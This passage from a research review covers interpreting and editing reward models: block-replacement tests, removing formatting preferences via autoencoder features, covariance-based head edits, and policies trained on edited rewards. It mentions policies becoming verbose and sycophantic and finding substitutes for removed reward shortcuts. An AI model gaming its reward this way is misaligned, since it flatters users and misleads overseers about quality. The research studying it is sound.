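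For the causal test, Nadaf replaced each of the 64 blocks' activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected one and measured the change in score. The rank correlation between a block's contribution and its effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so large contributions did not predict large effects. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing the first MLP changed the score by 30.31.

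That last number is a reason to be cautious about the intervention. Replacing one early block moved Skywork's score nearly five times as far as the average gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair, which was 6.4. Combining early activations from one text with the rest of another may put the network in a state that no real response produces. The test also used only one pair for each of three dimensions, because each pair takes about 30 minutes. Three pairs are enough to show that contributions can be misleading, but not to estimate how often they are.

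The library's bias probes also use only one to three pairs each. They suggest that Skywork penalizes confident wording and ArmoRM rewards it, but this contrast is based on two pairs. Another test adds the direction for a concept, such as agreement, to Skywork's activations and measures how fast the score rises. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and the head's weights, so the test added little information beyond the cosine.

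### Editing a reward model

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tried to remove a preference for formatting from six trained reward models. They compared 500 answers with and without Markdown markup, such as bold text and headings, and found the ten autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to it. Most features that responded to markup were in the first few layers. When a model scored an answer, they set the ten features to zero, rebuilt the hidden representation and let the rest of the network run as usual.

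If the explanation is right, accuracy should rise when the wrong answer is better formatted, fall when the right answer is, and stay the same when the formatting matches. The average changes were close to this prediction, at +7.3, −5.1 and −1.0 points. A cruder edit, which subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, cut Skywork's accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8% when the right answer was better formatted and raised it from 47.3% to 81.5% when the wrong answer was. This edit seems to have reversed the model's preference for formatting rather than removed it.

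Rebuilding the representation changes scores slightly even when no feature is removed, so a fair control uses the same reconstruction with every feature left on. The same feature can also affect different models differently. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they found in Skywork to another Llama-based reward model, that model's overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the head. For an attribute such as length, let C be the vector of covariances between the attribute's measured strength and each number in the hidden representation. The new weights are

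w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

The covariance between score and attribute is w · C, and the edit multiplies it by 1 − λ. For example, if w = (3, 1), C = (1, 1) and λ = 1, then w′ = (1, −1) and the covariance falls from 4 to 0. As with ODIN, the covariance falls across a dataset but not necessarily among answers to one prompt. The researchers chose λ separately for each attribute, with a limit on how much accuracy on ordinary preferences could fall.

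For each new dataset, the method ranks the edits without preference labels, using how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit changes the scores. Applying only the top-ranked edit raised average accuracy across five reward models by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three bias benchmarks. Editing along the direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the same attribute raised it by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. A direction can therefore represent an attribute well but be a poor guide to how the score depends on it.

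Nadaf had listed training a policy on an edited reward as future work. Liu and colleagues did this with two small language models, using both the original version of a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a version with a combination of edits. Another language model judged the answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
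| Qwen, 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen, 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama, 3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama, 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama, 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the edited reward, both policies became less wordy and less sycophantic, at equal or better quality. A weaker training signal alone wouldn't explain this, because the Qwen policy's quality improved more with the edited reward than with the original. But the edits changed several attributes at once, so the result can't confirm the explanation for any one of them.

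### Checking an explanation

These studies suggest a procedure for testing a claim such as "this feature makes the reward model favour long answers":

1. **Predict.** Before editing anything, write down which scores should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same. Include a prediction about the policy, such as shorter answers with no loss of accuracy.
2. **Intervene.** Edit the one part that the explanation names and rescore pairs that differ only in the suspected attribute. Make an equally large edit in an unrelated direction as a control.
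3. **Train again.** Train policies from the same starting point against the original, edited and control rewards, with several seeds each, and compare their behaviour with the prediction.

Training again matters because a policy can find a substitute for the shortcut that the edit removed.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Policy trained on the changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley and Lecue | Nothing; they read the tree to explain a failure | No |
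| Kalra and Brown | The cart's starting position | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | One feature's weight | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Training labels | No |
| Nadaf | One block's activations at a time | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Ten formatting features | No |
| Liu and colleagues | The head, for several attributes together | Yes |

A small tree would be a good place to test one explanation fully, because a designer knows exactly which states each edit affects. Kalra and Brown propose repairing faulty trees as future work. In CartPole, if a designer adds a question about the cart's position to the tree and trains a new policy, the cart should stay on the track even when it starts at the edge.
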